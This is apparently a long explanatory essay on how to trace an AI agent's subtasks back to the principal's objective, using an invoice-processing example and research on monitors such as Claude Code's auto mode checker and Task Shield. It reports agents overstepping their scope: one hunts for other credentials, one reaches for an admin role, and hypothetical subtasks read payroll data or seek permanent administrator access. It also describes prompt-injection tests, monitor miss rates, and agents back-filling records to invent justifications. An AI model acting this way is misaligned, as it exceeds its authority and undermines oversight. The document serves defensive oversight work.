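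Such a graph could help check a trace record. If the orchestrator claimed that T-7 served O-1, but no later call opened the payroll file, the claim would look doubtful. Wu and colleagues found something similar when they compared several runs of one biology task. In the lower-scoring runs, they found extra calls away from the main path, which they suggest as candidates for removal.

A file's connection to the rest of the graph doesn't show that the agent was justified in reading it. Suppose a later call did open the payroll file, to look for employees posing as suppliers. The file would then be well connected, but the graph still couldn't show whether the company wanted a fraud investigation. The graph also can't be reconstructed until after the agent has read everyone's salary, whereas a record of purpose can exist before the work starts.

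It is also not yet clear how accurate these graphs are. Wu and colleagues have marked the correct links by hand in only ten logs, 234 links in all. They describe the results so far as promising but don't give an error rate. Wang and colleagues cataloged 26 benchmarks and datasets and found none that tests a complete chain of provenance.

Wang and colleagues want provenance records to include two details that would also improve trace records. The first is how the record was made. A link that the creating agent declared and a link that a model inferred later deserve different amounts of trust, and the author field alone may not distinguish them. The second is what protects the record from changes, which few of the systems they reviewed report. An agent that can edit its own records could give T-7 a parent after somebody asks about it. If the records go into a log that agents can add to but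 not alter, the timestamp will at least show that the explanation was added late.

### Measuring coverage

With the links in place, two fractions show how complete they are. Let $T$ be the set of subtasks and $S$ the set of statements in the objective. Write $t \to s$ if a chain of links leads from subtask $t$ up to statement $s$. *Upward coverage* is the share of subtasks that reach some statement:

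$$C_{\text{up}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \to s \text{ for some } s \in S\}|}{|T|} = \frac{10}{12} \approx 83\%$$

*Downward coverage* is the share of statements that some subtask reaches:

$$C_{\text{down}} = \frac{|\{s \in S : t \to s \text{ for some } t \in T\}|}{|S|} = \frac{3}{4} = 75\%$$

T-7 and T-11 lower the first figure, and C-3 lowers the second. Spec Kit's analyze command gives only downward coverage as a percentage. It lists the tasks that match no requirement but doesn't calculate their share of all tasks.

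The definitions use whole chains because counting only immediate parents can overstate coverage. Suppose an agent adds T-11.1, to choose a name for the administrator account, under T-11, which has no chain to a statement. If any parent were enough, upward coverage would rise from 10 of 12 to 11 of 13, or 85%, even though the plan now contains more unexplained work. Counting only chains that reach a statement gives 10 of 13, or 77%.

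Even the correct formula can easily give an inflated score. If the orchestrator splits T-4 into ten smaller subtasks and keeps T-4 itself, upward coverage rises to 20 of 22, or 91%, even though T-7 and T-11 still have no parent. A model that wrongly matched T-7 to O-1 would also raise the original figure, to 11 of 12, or 92%. Downward coverage has the same weakness, because the company's objective would score 100% if it were written as one long sentence. The percentages are therefore most useful for comparing versions of the same plan. A reviewer will usually learn more from a list of the unlinked items, which would show that T-11, a request for permanent administrator access, has no parent.

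The result also depends on what counts as covered. In Mintlify's sample report, three of seven requirements have full coverage, two have partial coverage and two have none. Coverage is 71% if the partially covered requirements count and 43% if they don't.

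## Deciding what to do with a subtask that has no parent

A short program can list every subtask that the trace records don't link to any part of the objective. The list doesn't show whether a subtask is pointless or somebody forgot to record its purpose. Someone has to decide that case by case, and the decision matters most for subtasks like T-11, which would give an AI agent permanent control of the accounting system.

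### Finding the subtasks

Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025), in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, model an orchestrator that turns a user's request into a directed acyclic graph of subtasks. The connections in such a graph have a direction and never lead back to where they started. If the trace links have the same shape, a program can check them in three steps:

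1. Start at a subtask and follow its links upward, from parent to parent.
2. If no path reaches a statement in the current version of the objective, flag the subtask.
3. After doing this for every subtask, list the statements that no path reached.

In the invoice project, the program flags T-7 (payroll records) and T-11 (administrator access), and lists C-3, the limit on payment terms. If the company later withdraws its spending limit, C-2, the program will also flag T-10.

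In real records, two subtasks may each name the other as their parent, forming a loop. Neither looks like an orphan, but neither has a path to a statement, and a program that doesn't check for loops would follow the links forever. The program should record which items it has visited and flag the subtask if it runs out of new items before reaching a statement. Allegrini and colleagues warn of a similar loop in delegation, where one agent passes a task to another agent that passes it back.

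The program also flags everything below an orphan, such as T-11.1, the subtask of naming the administrator account. A reviewer should start with T-11, since the account won't need a name if the company refuses to create it.

Each path has to end at something the human principal wrote. An instruction from the orchestrator isn't enough, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. In auto mode, Anthropic's AI programming tool Claude Code uses a separate model as a checker, which decides whether to allow actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. A subagent receives the orchestrator's instruction where a user's request normally appears, so to a checker that looks only at the subagent, "tasks look fully authorized". Anthropic therefore also runs the check when the orchestrator hands over a subtask, while the checker can still compare the subtask with what the user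 asked for.

### Dropping it, adding a parent or keeping it

The orchestrator can drop a flagged subtask without asking anyone. It should leave a note that it did so, or another agent may create the same subtask again.

If the subtask serves something the principal wants, the principal can add the missing statement to the objective. Only the principal should be able to do this, because an orchestrator that could add its own statements could create a parent for any subtask. NASA lets project teams add missing requirements, but those teams answer to the agency for the result. *AIRGuard* (2026), a design for a guard between an agent and its tools, has a restriction closer to what an orchestrator needs. In this design, anything the agent reads may inform its work, but only the user's task, a trusted policy or explicit consent can authorize an action that changes something.

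The last option is to keep the subtask as a derived subtask, much as aviation does with derived requirements. The agent writes down why the work is necessary, and someone outside the branch of the plan that produced the subtask decides whether it may go ahead.

The orchestrator should first explain why T-7 needs the payroll records. Suppose it answers that it wanted to look for employees posing as suppliers. That is a sensible reason to read payroll records, but a fake supplier can send error-free invoices, so the work does little for O-1. The company may decide that it wants a fraud investigation and add a statement, O-2, requesting one. Otherwise, the orchestrator should drop T-7.

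T-11 has a real need behind it, because the orchestrator can't correct the supplier database (T-4) without permission to edit it. But permission to edit names and addresses until 31 March would be enough, so the orchestrator should drop T-11 and create T-13, a request for this narrower access. T-13 can have T-4 as its parent, but it should still go to the company's security staff as a derived subtask, because a request to correct some entries doesn't by itself grant new permissions.

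Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar case inside the company. An employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The checker blocked the action because the role granted far more access than the request required.

C-3 has the opposite fault, a missing child, which the orchestrator can repair without anyone's permission. It could add T-14, which saves every supplier's payment terms at the start and checks the current terms against that copy after each change to the database. This would catch a merged entry with the wrong terms, but T-5 can delay payments without changing the written terms, so T-14 should also compare how long suppliers actually wait to be paid.

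### Hard cases

Some useful work serves no statement directly. For example, backing up the supplier database before T-4 and logging the changes don't reduce errors. An orchestrator could link each backup to the subtask it protects, or the principal could add one standing statement, such as "Keep enough records for staff to undo any change". The statement has to be this specific because an orchestrator could link almost any orphan to a vaguer one.

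Exploration is harder to judge because nobody knows its use in advance. For example, the orchestrator might consider reading 200 supplier emails in case they mention a cause of errors that T-2 missed. It can link the reading to O-1 if it writes down the question the emails might answer and accepts a limit, say one hour and no attachments. After the hour, it stops unless it can name something it found.

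The limit should also cover what the agent may look at. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts some reading as outside the scope of a request. By its definition, an agent that changes nothing hasn't overstepped if it reads ordinary files without being asked, but it has if it reads places likely to hold secrets, such as stored passwords or the history of typed commands.

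The hardest subtasks to judge are those that acquire access, money or computing power, because these help with almost any goal. An orchestrator can truthfully link T-11 to O-1, since an administrator can fix invoice errors faster than anyone else, but the reviewer learns almost nothing from the link. In one incident that Anthropic describes, an agent's login failed partway through a task, and it began searching the computer's settings for other credentials. The search could look reasonable because a working credential would have helped the agent finish, but the user might have stored it there for a different purpose.

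Anthropic's checker therefore has to decide whether the user authorized an action, even if the action is connected to the user's goal. When an agent asks for access or resources, a reviewer can also ask how much the work needs and when the agent will give them back. Suppose the orchestrator wants to spend $18,000 on a year of computing capacity. This is within the budget in C-2 and might speed up T-3, but the project ends on 31 March, so the company would also be paying for capacity after that date.

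### Whether to stop while a flag is open

The orchestrator rarely has to stop the whole project. It can pause the flagged subtask and anything that needs its results, and carry on with the rest. Whether it needs to pause them at all depends on what the company could undo if the reviewer rejects the subtask.

| Step with an open flag | Can the company undo it? | What to do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
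| Draft an extra invoice template | Yes, by deleting it | Continue |
| Edit supplier entries after a backup | Yes, until somebody pays an invoice using the new entries | Continue, but pause before the next payment |
| Email suppliers about a new procedure | No | Pause |
| Read payroll records | No | Pause |
| Obtain administrator access | Partly: the company can withdraw the access but may be unable to reverse what the agent did with it | Pause |

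Claude Code's auto mode roughly follows this principle. It lets the agent edit files in the project folder without a check, because programmers can review and reverse those edits with version control. It also doesn't check file reads, which is reasonable for most code but not for payroll records, because an agent that has read the salaries may repeat them in a summary or in its instructions to another agent.

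When auto mode blocks a step, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to do the work. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the system stops the agent and escalates to the user. A mistaken block therefore usually requires only one more attempt.

Some evidence suggests that asking first helps. Qu and colleagues gave four AI programming tools 500 harmless requests, such as tidying up a folder, and counted the runs in which the agent did something outside the request. In one scenario, agents deleted the only copy of a set of passwords along with the rubbish. OpenHands, which asks before it continues, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model. The three more permissive tools overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7%. OpenHands also completed 75% of its tasks, slightly more than the others. However, its figures leave out runs that timed out, and the tools also differ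 in ways other than whether they ask.

### Task Shield and its successors

So far the check has relied on the parent that an agent recorded. A system can also have a model judge directly whether each step serves the user's goal. *The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) describes an early and influential version, designed to stop agents from obeying instructions hidden in the documents they read. Task Shield looks for steps that don't contribute to what the user asked for, rather than trying to recognize harmful instructions.

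A language model first extracts the user's instructions, which make up the set $S$. For each later step $e$, which may be an instruction or a use of a tool, the model gives a score $c(e,s)$ between 0 and 1 for how much the step contributes to each instruction $s$. Task Shield adds up the scores:

$$C(e) = \sum_{s \in S} c(e,s)$$

Task Shield scores how much a step contributes to each of the user's goals and flags the step if the total is zero. If the user asks the agent to book a meeting room, looking up which rooms are free scores high because it is a necessary step, even though it books nothing. If the user asks the agent to share the project budget, searching recent files for it gets a medium score because the search is a reasonable attempt that may fail. When Task Shield flags a step, it sends the agent a message that identifies the misaligned part and repeats the user's goals, and then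 lets the agent try again.

Jia and colleagues tested Task Shield on AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 73% of them with Task Shield and 69% without it. When the tasks included hidden instructions, GPT-4o carried those out 2% of the time with Task Shield and 48% without it. The smaller GPT-4o mini completed 68% of the ordinary tasks either way. These are good results for models that are now two years old, and they show that a contribution check doesn't have to make an agent less useful. They don't show how many legitimate steps Task Shield flagged.

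The threshold is also very lenient. If the model gave T-7 a score of 0.1 because payroll is related to accounting, the subtask would pass. T-11 would almost certainly pass, since more access contributes to nearly everything.

Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) tested Task Shield on newer models in *No More, No Less*. In each task, the agent found a hint it needed next to an unrelated instruction, such as saving the computer's system version to a file. GPT-5.4 mini followed the unrelated instruction in 65% of runs without Task Shield and in 7% with it, while the share of tasks it solved fell only from 36% to 33%. Two other models, MiniMax-M2.7 and Qwen-3.6, showed no comparable benefit. Mavali and colleagues point out that Task Shield relies on the agent's own model to judge what is relevant. A model that can't distinguish a useful hint from a distraction while working may also fail to do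 so when judging relevance for Task Shield.

Auto mode uses a separate checker, which receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations. A fast filter first gives a yes or no, leaning toward blocking. If the answer is no, the model reviews the action again, this time with reasoning. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 actions from its employees' real work and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. The filter alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the bad ones. With the second review, false alarms fell to 0.4%, but misses rose to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission, which amounts to accepting a false parent for the action.

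*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) describes a system in which the model does most of its judging before the work begins. The model reads the objective and the list of available tools once, then writes a plan of which tools the task needs, with what inputs and in what order. Ordinary code compares each action with the plan in about six microseconds. The strictest version raised a flag in 40% of harmless AgentDojo tasks, partly because at least 15% of the tasks needed a tool missing from the plan.

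Rules about order caused the most false flags for the protection they gave, which makes sense because a step isn't pointless just because it's done early. Without those rules, and with an exemption for looking up the user's own data, the share of harmless tasks with a flag fell to 25%. Shavit then had a reasoning model review the remaining flags for one set of plans, which lowered the share from 28% to 21% without clearing any of the 226 harmful actions in the test. The exemption is based on the assumption that harm comes from changing or sending something. As Shavit acknowledges, it would miss a leak through reading alone, so it could let T-7 through.

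Checks based on fixed rules have a similar problem. The check in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) is based on the type of action. It raised an alarm in 36 of 123 harmless runs (29%). In banking tasks the figure was 79%, because a payment the user wants is the same type of action as one the user doesn't want. The paper recommends using the check to choose what people should review, not to block actions.

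Better records could remove some of these false alarms. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) examines all 22 of its runs that had false alarms. In 15 of them, the user had named the recipient of a payment or message in ordinary prose, which the check didn't read. The action had a parent, but not in a form the program could use. Numbered statements would help with this kind of mistake.

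### What false alarms do to reviewers

Suppose an orchestrator creates 1,000 subtasks, and 20 of them serve no purpose that the principal has stated. A check catches 18 of the 20 but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 980, which is 49 subtasks. The reviewer receives 67 flags, and only 18 of them, or 27%, are correct.

In general, let $p$ be the share of subtasks that serve no purpose, $r$ the share of those that the check catches, and $f$ the share of good subtasks that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are real is then:

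$$\frac{pr}{pr + (1-p)f} = \frac{0.02 \times 0.9}{0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.05} \approx 27\%$$

When nearly all subtasks are good, even a small $f$ produces more false alarms than there are orphans to find. Anthropic's error rates show how much a second look can change this, if one assumes that they would hold for subtasks as they did for actions:

| Check | Orphans caught, of 20 | False alarms | Flags in all | Real flags |
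|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 18 | 49 | 67 | 27% |
| Auto mode, fast filter only | 19 | 83 | 102 | 18% |
| Auto mode, with second look | 17 | 4 | 21 | 81% |

With the second look, about two more orphans are missed, but the reviewer gets about 80 fewer false alarms. The miss rates come from only 52 cases, so the number of orphans caught is less certain than the number of false alarms.

A reviewer who approved all 67 flags in the first row without reading them would be right 73% of the time, and people do seem to approve requests this way. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands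 early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

If reviewers did no better than the average tester, they would stop two or three of the 18 real orphans. They might do better, because each tester saw only one dangerous command and the testers were not protecting their own projects. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it sells the automated alternative.

People examine plans more closely than single requests. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of single requests. They may reject a plan for many reasons unrelated to safety, but the gap suggests that reviewers should see the flags together, next to the plan, before the work starts. A reviewer who sees T-11 beside T-4 can ask why correcting addresses requires an administrator. Flags on irreversible steps should come first.

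The example assumes that 2% of subtasks serve no purpose, but nobody has measured the true share. Qu and colleagues found out-of-scope actions in an average of 10.8% of runs across their combinations of tool and model, and *SNARE* (2026), a related test, found them in 19.5%. If 10.8% of subtasks served no purpose, the same check would raise about 142 flags, and 69% of them would be correct. Both tests count whole runs and use situations that encourage agents to exceed their scope, so the share among ordinary subtasks is probably lower.

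A company that states its objectives and limits clearly will probably have even fewer orphan subtasks. When Qu and colleagues removed the passage stating what the agent was allowed to do, out-of-scope actions in Claude Code rose by 12 to 17 percentage points in 76 selected scenarios. The effect shrank to 2.6 points for one model in a broader set where other details also varied. If orphans do become rarer, a larger share of the check's flags will be false unless the check also improves.

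## Showing that the linked subtasks together meet the objective

Every subtask linked to O-1 in the invoice project could reduce errors, and the company could still miss its 1% target. A trace link records that a subtask is relevant to its parent, but not whether the parent's subtasks are together enough to achieve it.

Suppose T-2, which sorts the errors by cause, finds three kinds. The orchestrator then estimates how many of each kind its subtasks will remove:

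| Kind of error | Invoices affected | Subtasks that reduce it | Share removed | Invoices still affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same invoice entered twice | 2.2% | T-3 | 80% | 0.44% |
| Amount misread | 1.1% | T-5 and T-6 | 70% | 0.33% |
| Wrong supplier | 0.7% | T-4 | 50% | 0.35% |
| All errors | 4.0% | | 72% | 1.12% |

If $e_i$ is the share of invoices with error $i$ and $r_i$ is the share of those errors that the subtasks remove, the error rate at the end is:

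$$\sum_i e_i(1 - r_i) = 2.2 \times 0.2 + 1.1 \times 0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 1.12\%$$

Each of the four links is sound, and a search for orphans would find nothing wrong with these subtasks, but the plan still falls short of the objective by 0.12 percentage points. A small improvement, such as catching 86% of the double entries instead of 80%, would close the gap, but nobody would know it was needed without adding up the subtasks' expected effects.

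### Satisfaction arguments

A *satisfaction argument* is an explanation of why a set of children is enough to meet their parent. *Advanced Traceability*, a chapter of Hull, Jackson and Dick's textbook on requirements engineering, uses the example of a military vehicle to show why engineers need one. The parent requirement is that a driver can take the vehicle over "terrain type 4A". The three requirements linked to it are that the vehicle must send power to all its wheels, clear the ground by at least 25 centimeters, and weigh no more than 1.5 tonnes. Someone who doesn't design vehicles can see that all three relate to rough ground, but can't tell whether they are enough.

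Hull, Jackson and Dick put the missing reasoning in a separate statement between the parent and the children. In the fuller version of their example, the engineers also record a piece of *domain knowledge*, a fact or assumption about the world. In this case, it is that the terrain can support half a tonne per axle. They then add a fourth child, which requires the vehicle to have three axles. Three axles at half a tonne each give the weight limit of 1.5 tonnes.

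The shorter version also needed that fourth child requirement. A vehicle with two axles could meet all three original requirements and still get stuck, because each axle would press on the mud with 0.75 tonnes. The omission is hard to see in a list of links until somebody writes down how much load the mud can bear.

A satisfaction argument also records how the children combine. In another of the chapter's examples, a cooker must boil ten liters of water in four minutes, and three requirements link to this one: a 3-kilowatt electric plate, a gas ring, and a gas supply at a certain pressure. They look like three things to build, but the cooker needs only the plate, or else the ring and the gas supply together:

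$$\text{plate} \lor (\text{ring} \land \text{supply})$$

An engineer who can't obtain the plate then knows that the cooker can still meet its requirement.

The cooker example also shows that a well-organized argument can be false. Heating ten liters of water from 20°C to boiling takes about 3.3 million joules. A 3-kilowatt plate delivers 720,000 joules in four minutes, only enough to warm the water by about 17 degrees. The numbers are presumably only illustrative, but an orchestrator could easily make the same kind of mistake in a real plan. Requiring the argument to include its calculation would make such mistakes much easier to catch.

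Domain knowledge can also become false after someone writes it down. Hull, Jackson and Dick attribute a series of accidents on the New York subway in the 1970s to an assumption about trains' stopping distance. Trains had become heavier over the years and needed more distance to stop, so the unchanged signaling software no longer kept them far enough apart.

For O-1, the domain knowledge is the table of errors and removal rates, which are less certain than they look. If T-1 samples 1,000 invoices, about 40 will contain errors, and only about seven of those will name the wrong supplier. A count of seven is consistent with a true rate of wrong-supplier errors anywhere from 0.4% to 1.2%. The plan would meet the target at 0.4%, leaving an overall error rate of 0.97%, but miss it at 1.2%, leaving 1.37%. The company should therefore take a larger sample or have the orchestrator aim well below 1%.

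### Conditions for a sound set of children

Requirements engineers can write a satisfaction argument as $S, K \vdash R$, which means that the specification $S$ and the domain knowledge $K$ must together be enough to prove the requirement $R$. *Requirements Satisfiability with In-Context Learning* (2024) traces this formulation to Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson.

Goal-oriented requirements engineering applies the same idea to goals and subgoals. Its best-known method is KAOS, which the Belgian computer scientist Axel van Lamsweerde and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. In KAOS, a set of subgoals $G_1, \dots, G_n$ is a sound refinement of a goal $G$, given domain knowledge $D$, if it meets three conditions:

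| Condition | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | $G_1, \dots, G_n, D \models G$ | If the subgoals succeed and the domain knowledge is true, the goal succeeds |
| Consistent | $G_1, \dots, G_n, D \not\models \text{false}$ | The subgoals can all succeed together |
| Minimal | For each $i$: $\{G_j : j \neq i\}, D \not\models G$ | Without any one of the subgoals, the others would not be enough |

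The invoice plan fails the first condition, since its subtasks could all work as expected and leave 1.12%.

The second condition is needed because anything follows from a contradiction. A plan with two incompatible subtasks would therefore pass the first test for every possible goal. T-5 may be incompatible with T-14, the later subtask that checks whether suppliers wait longer for their money. If rejecting an invoice always delays the payment, T-5 cannot do its work without T-14 reporting a violation of C-3. If the orchestrator drops T-5 for this reason, and the template in T-6 alone removes only 50% of the misread amounts, the final error rate rises to 1.34%. Dropping T-5 protects one statement of the objective but makes another harder to meet, so somebody has to check the whole objective again.

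The third condition rules out work that the goal doesn't need. *A Theory-driven Interpretation and Elaboration of Verification and Validation* (2025) has a similar condition that each requirement in a minimal set must be necessary to meet at least one of the customer's needs. It also proves that every valid set of requirements contains a minimal set, but that a set can contain a minimal set and still be invalid. This makes sense because an extra requirement may conflict with the others. For the same reason, an orchestrator can't make a plan safe just by adding subtasks.

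### The reason that DO-178C leaves out

Aviation engineers have used DO-178C and its predecessors since 1982. Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the standard's implicit argument and looked for explanations of why the evidence it requires is enough. They divided each part of the argument into a conclusion, the premises that support it, and a *warrant*, which is the reason those premises are sufficient.

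For the least critical software it covers, DO-178C gives three premises for concluding that the high-level software requirements satisfactorily refine the system requirements. The high-level requirements must comply with the system requirements, be accurate and consistent, and trace to the system requirements. Holloway and Graydon found no explanation, in the standard or its supporting document, of why these premises suffice. They had decided not to speculate, so the warrant they wrote merely asserts that the premises are sufficient. The argument that the finished program meets the high-level requirements has the same gap. DO-178C also doesn't define what "accurate" means for a requirement.

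The evidence may still be sufficient in practice. The premise about compliance probably provides most of the support, because an engineer can't honestly conclude that the software requirements comply without considering whether they cover everything the system needs. However, the standard relies on this judgment without spelling out the reasoning behind it. An experienced aviation engineer may judge this well, but a company that copies the checklist for its AI agents has no reason to expect the same judgment from whoever fills it in, so it should also ask for the reasoning.

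### Finding the children that a parent needs

If engineers write requirements precisely enough, a program can prove the parent from its children and then work out which children the proof needs. *Efficient Generation of Inductive Validity Cores for Safety Properties* (Ghassabani, Gacek and Whalen, 2016) describes how to do this for models of software. The goal is a *minimal* set, which proves the parent but has no smaller part that would also prove it. The simplest method is to remove one item at a time, try the proof again, and leave the item out if the proof still works.

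The infusion pump makes a small example. Its top requirement, SYS-1, is that the pump must stop within one second of air entering the line. Assume that the motor stops within 0.3 seconds of losing power, and that four requirements now link to SYS-1:

- **SW-1:** The software reads the air sensor ten times a second.
- **SW-2:** The software cuts power to the motor within half a second of a bad reading.
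- **HW-1:** A backup relay cuts power to the motor within half a second of a bad reading.
- **SW-3:** The software sends each day's sensor readings to the manufacturer.

SW-1 and SW-2 are enough, because a reading may come 0.1 seconds after the air, the power goes off at most 0.5 seconds later, and the motor takes another 0.3 seconds to stop, which makes 0.9 seconds. The removal method gets there in four steps:

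1. Remove SW-3. The pump still stops in time, so SW-3 stays out.
2. Remove HW-1. SW-2 still cuts the power, so HW-1 stays out.
3. Remove SW-2. Nothing cuts the power now, so SW-2 goes back in.
4. Remove SW-1. Nothing detects the air now, so SW-1 goes back in.

If the program had tried removing SW-2 before HW-1, it would have dropped SW-2 and kept HW-1, the relay. Both {SW-1, SW-2} and {SW-1, HW-1} are minimal, so there are two correct satisfaction arguments, and an engineer who documents only one has an incomplete record.

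Murugesan, Whalen, Ghassabani and Heimdahl therefore proposed in *Complete Traceability for Requirements in Satisfaction Arguments* (2016) that engineers find all the minimal sets and sort the requirements by how many of the sets they appear in:

| Requirement | Appears in | Category |
|---|---|---|
| SW-1 | All minimal sets | Must |
| SW-2 | Some | May |
| HW-1 | Some | May |
| SW-3 | None | Irrelevant |

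The result for SW-3 is the most interesting one for AI agents. Somebody gave SW-3 a parent, perhaps because it also concerns the air sensor, so it no longer counts as an orphan and raises the coverage figures. The proof shows that it contributes nothing to meeting SYS-1. An agent that invents a plausible parent for a pointless subtask would fail this test, if the objective were precise enough for anyone to run it.

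KAOS's minimality condition would reject the full set partly because SW-2 and HW-1 do the same job, but engineers install a backup because the first device may fail. They can solve this by stating in the parent requirement that the pump must stop in time even if either way of cutting the power fails. Both HW-1 and SW-2 then become necessary.

An item can also help with a goal and still be irrelevant to a numerical target. Suppose the orchestrator has dropped T-5, so T-6 removes only 50% of the misread amounts, or 0.55 points. The company then adds T-15, a second check by a clerk, which removes another 0.7 points of errors whatever else happens. The orchestrator needs to remove 3.0 points to reduce errors from 4% to 1%. T-3, T-6 and T-15 remove 3.01 points without T-4, and no combination that leaves out any of these three reaches 3.0. T-4 therefore belongs to no minimal set of subtasks that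 meets the target, even though it reduces errors. The orchestrator might sensibly keep it anyway, since the plan has almost no margin without it.

These calculations are harder for real software. Ghassabani and colleagues point out that removing items one at a time requires a new proof attempt for each removal, and that some attempts may never finish. Their faster method reuses information from the first proof to find a nearly minimal set.

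A proof can also depend on assumptions that nobody has checked. Brugger, Keusch and colleagues (2026), in *Using Proof Dependencies to Manage Verification Projects*, give the example of a program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to $n$. Its specification allows any $n$ up to 1,000 and requires the result $n(n+1)/2$. The verification tool accepts the program, but the proof relies on an assumption in the code that amounts to $n$ not being negative. If $n$ is −3, which the specification allows, the program returns 0, but the formula gives 3.

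Brugger and colleagues trace each proof back to all the assumptions it uses, including indirect ones in other parts of the program. From this they calculate a measure of progress that reaches 100% only when the specifications constrain every statement in the code and no proof depends on an unproved assumption. For a plan like the invoice project, a similar analysis would list the three removal rates under O-1 as untested assumptions.

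### Mars Polar Lander

NASA lost contact with Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999, just before it was due to enter the Martian atmosphere and land. The spacecraft sent no data during its descent, so the special review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had to infer what had happened. The board reported in March 2000 that the most probable cause was the software shutting down the engines too early.

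The lander had three legs, each with a sensor to detect the ground. Engineers had seen in tests that when the legs unfolded, about 1,500 meters up, the jolt could make a sensor falsely signal a touchdown for a few hundredths of a second. The system requirements specified that the software should start reading the sensors early, to keep the processor load constant, but should not use the readings until the lander was close to the ground.

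The software requirements covered reading the sensors but omitted the rule against using the early readings. The software therefore stored the false signal from the legs. About 40 meters up, when it began to act on the sensors, it would have treated that signal as a touchdown and switched off the engines. The board calculated that the lander would then have hit the ground at about 22 meters per second instead of the planned 2.4.

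Ordinary trace links would not have exposed this error, because the system requirement had children that covered most of its content but left out one clause. If that clause had been a separate numbered requirement, it would have shown up as having no children. The requirements also didn't mention the false signals, so the programmers had no way to know why the clause mattered.

Testing didn't expose the error either. In one test of the legs, the engineers had wired the touchdown sensors incorrectly. After fixing the wiring they repeated the landing part of the test, but not the part in which the legs unfolded.

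### Asking a language model

Most requirements are written in ordinary prose, which proof tools can't process, so researchers have tried using language models to judge whether a requirement's children are enough to satisfy it. Poudel, Lin and Cleland-Huang (2023), in *Leveraging Transformer-based Language Models to Automate Requirements Satisfaction Assessment*, count a requirement as satisfied when all its main concepts appear in the design elements linked to it. In one of their examples, a thermostat must test itself at startup when somebody presses a button. The linked design elements describe the startup and the test, but none mentions a button, so the requirement isn't satisfied.

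The models had three tasks. In one, a design element was missing from a requirement's set. In another, an unrelated element had replaced a correct one. In the third, either could have happened, and the model had to identify which sets were complete. The best model, Sat-BERT, processes the requirement and all its design elements together. Across five datasets, it improved on an older method by an average of 125% in mean average precision, which measures how well a system ranks correct answers above wrong ones. The older method compared separate phrases and was not very accurate, so the large percentage partly reflects a low starting point.

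The bigger limitation is that the models look for the statement's concepts in the subtasks, which doesn't show that the subtasks are sufficient. The subtasks under O-1 mention supplier invoices, errors and every other concept in the statement, but they still leave an error rate of 1.12%. Poudel and colleagues describe a case where the wording could mislead people too. A drone must fly to given coordinates at a given speed, and the design has it plan a route, fly the route at that speed and work out when it has arrived. They suggest that a reader who knows little about drones might think flying the route at that speed was enough. Removing an element from a finished design also tests only whether a model detects the loss of something an engineer had already thought of.

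Later models can do more than match concepts. *Requirements Satisfiability with In-Context Learning* used OpenAI's GPT-4 to check descriptions of mobile apps against eight consent requirements from European privacy law. The model was right about 97% of the time when the app met the requirement and about 93% when it didn't. This is encouraging, but checking a description against a fixed legal rule is easier than predicting whether a dozen subtasks will together meet an objective.

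One recent approach gives the model a narrower job and leaves the final judgment to a person. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform where people and AI agents write mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Before a project begins, someone has to confirm that its main statements, written in code, mean the same as the original mathematics. An AI agent that hasn't seen the original translates the code back into ordinary mathematics, and a person compares the two versions. This is useful because the agent can't use the original to fill gaps in the code.

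A company could test a plan in the same way, by giving a fresh agent the subtasks without the objective and asking what they would achieve if they all succeeded. For the original 12 invoice subtasks, the agent might answer that they would reduce errors by about 72%, on time and within a budget. A person who compared this answer with the objective would notice that 72% falls short of the 75% reduction that O-1 requires, and that the answer doesn't mention payment terms. Nobody seems to have tried this test on agents' plans.

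### Fermat's Last Theorem

Mathematics is the clearest case where a computer can confirm that the pieces of a large plan are enough to meet its objective. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete version that a computer can check. Dozens of AI agents wrote it in Lean, a programming language for proofs, in 11 days with occasional directions from one researcher.

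The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. They also duplicated one another's work, according to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University laboratory whose researchers helped build the Prove2Me platform. The agents succeeded after they moved to Prove2Me, which keeps a shared graph linking each statement to the smaller ones below it.

The links in this graph are much stronger than ordinary trace links. To split a theorem into smaller ones, an agent submits what Chen and colleagues call a *proof-sketch*, which proves the parent on the assumption that its children are true. Lean can check the sketch before anyone has proved the children. If Lean accepts it, proving the children is enough to prove the parent. Nobody can edit a statement after submitting it, so later work can't undo this guarantee. In effect, every split comes with a satisfaction argument that a computer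 has checked, so the agent can't merely assert that the children are enough.

A valid sketch can still fail if it relies on a false theorem. In a different project on the platform, one agent's sketch broke a theorem into smaller ones that would have been enough to prove it, but a second agent disproved one of them. The first agent added a missing condition, and the corrected theorem completed that branch of the proof. An orchestrator can make a similar mistake by relying on a subtask that nobody can carry out.

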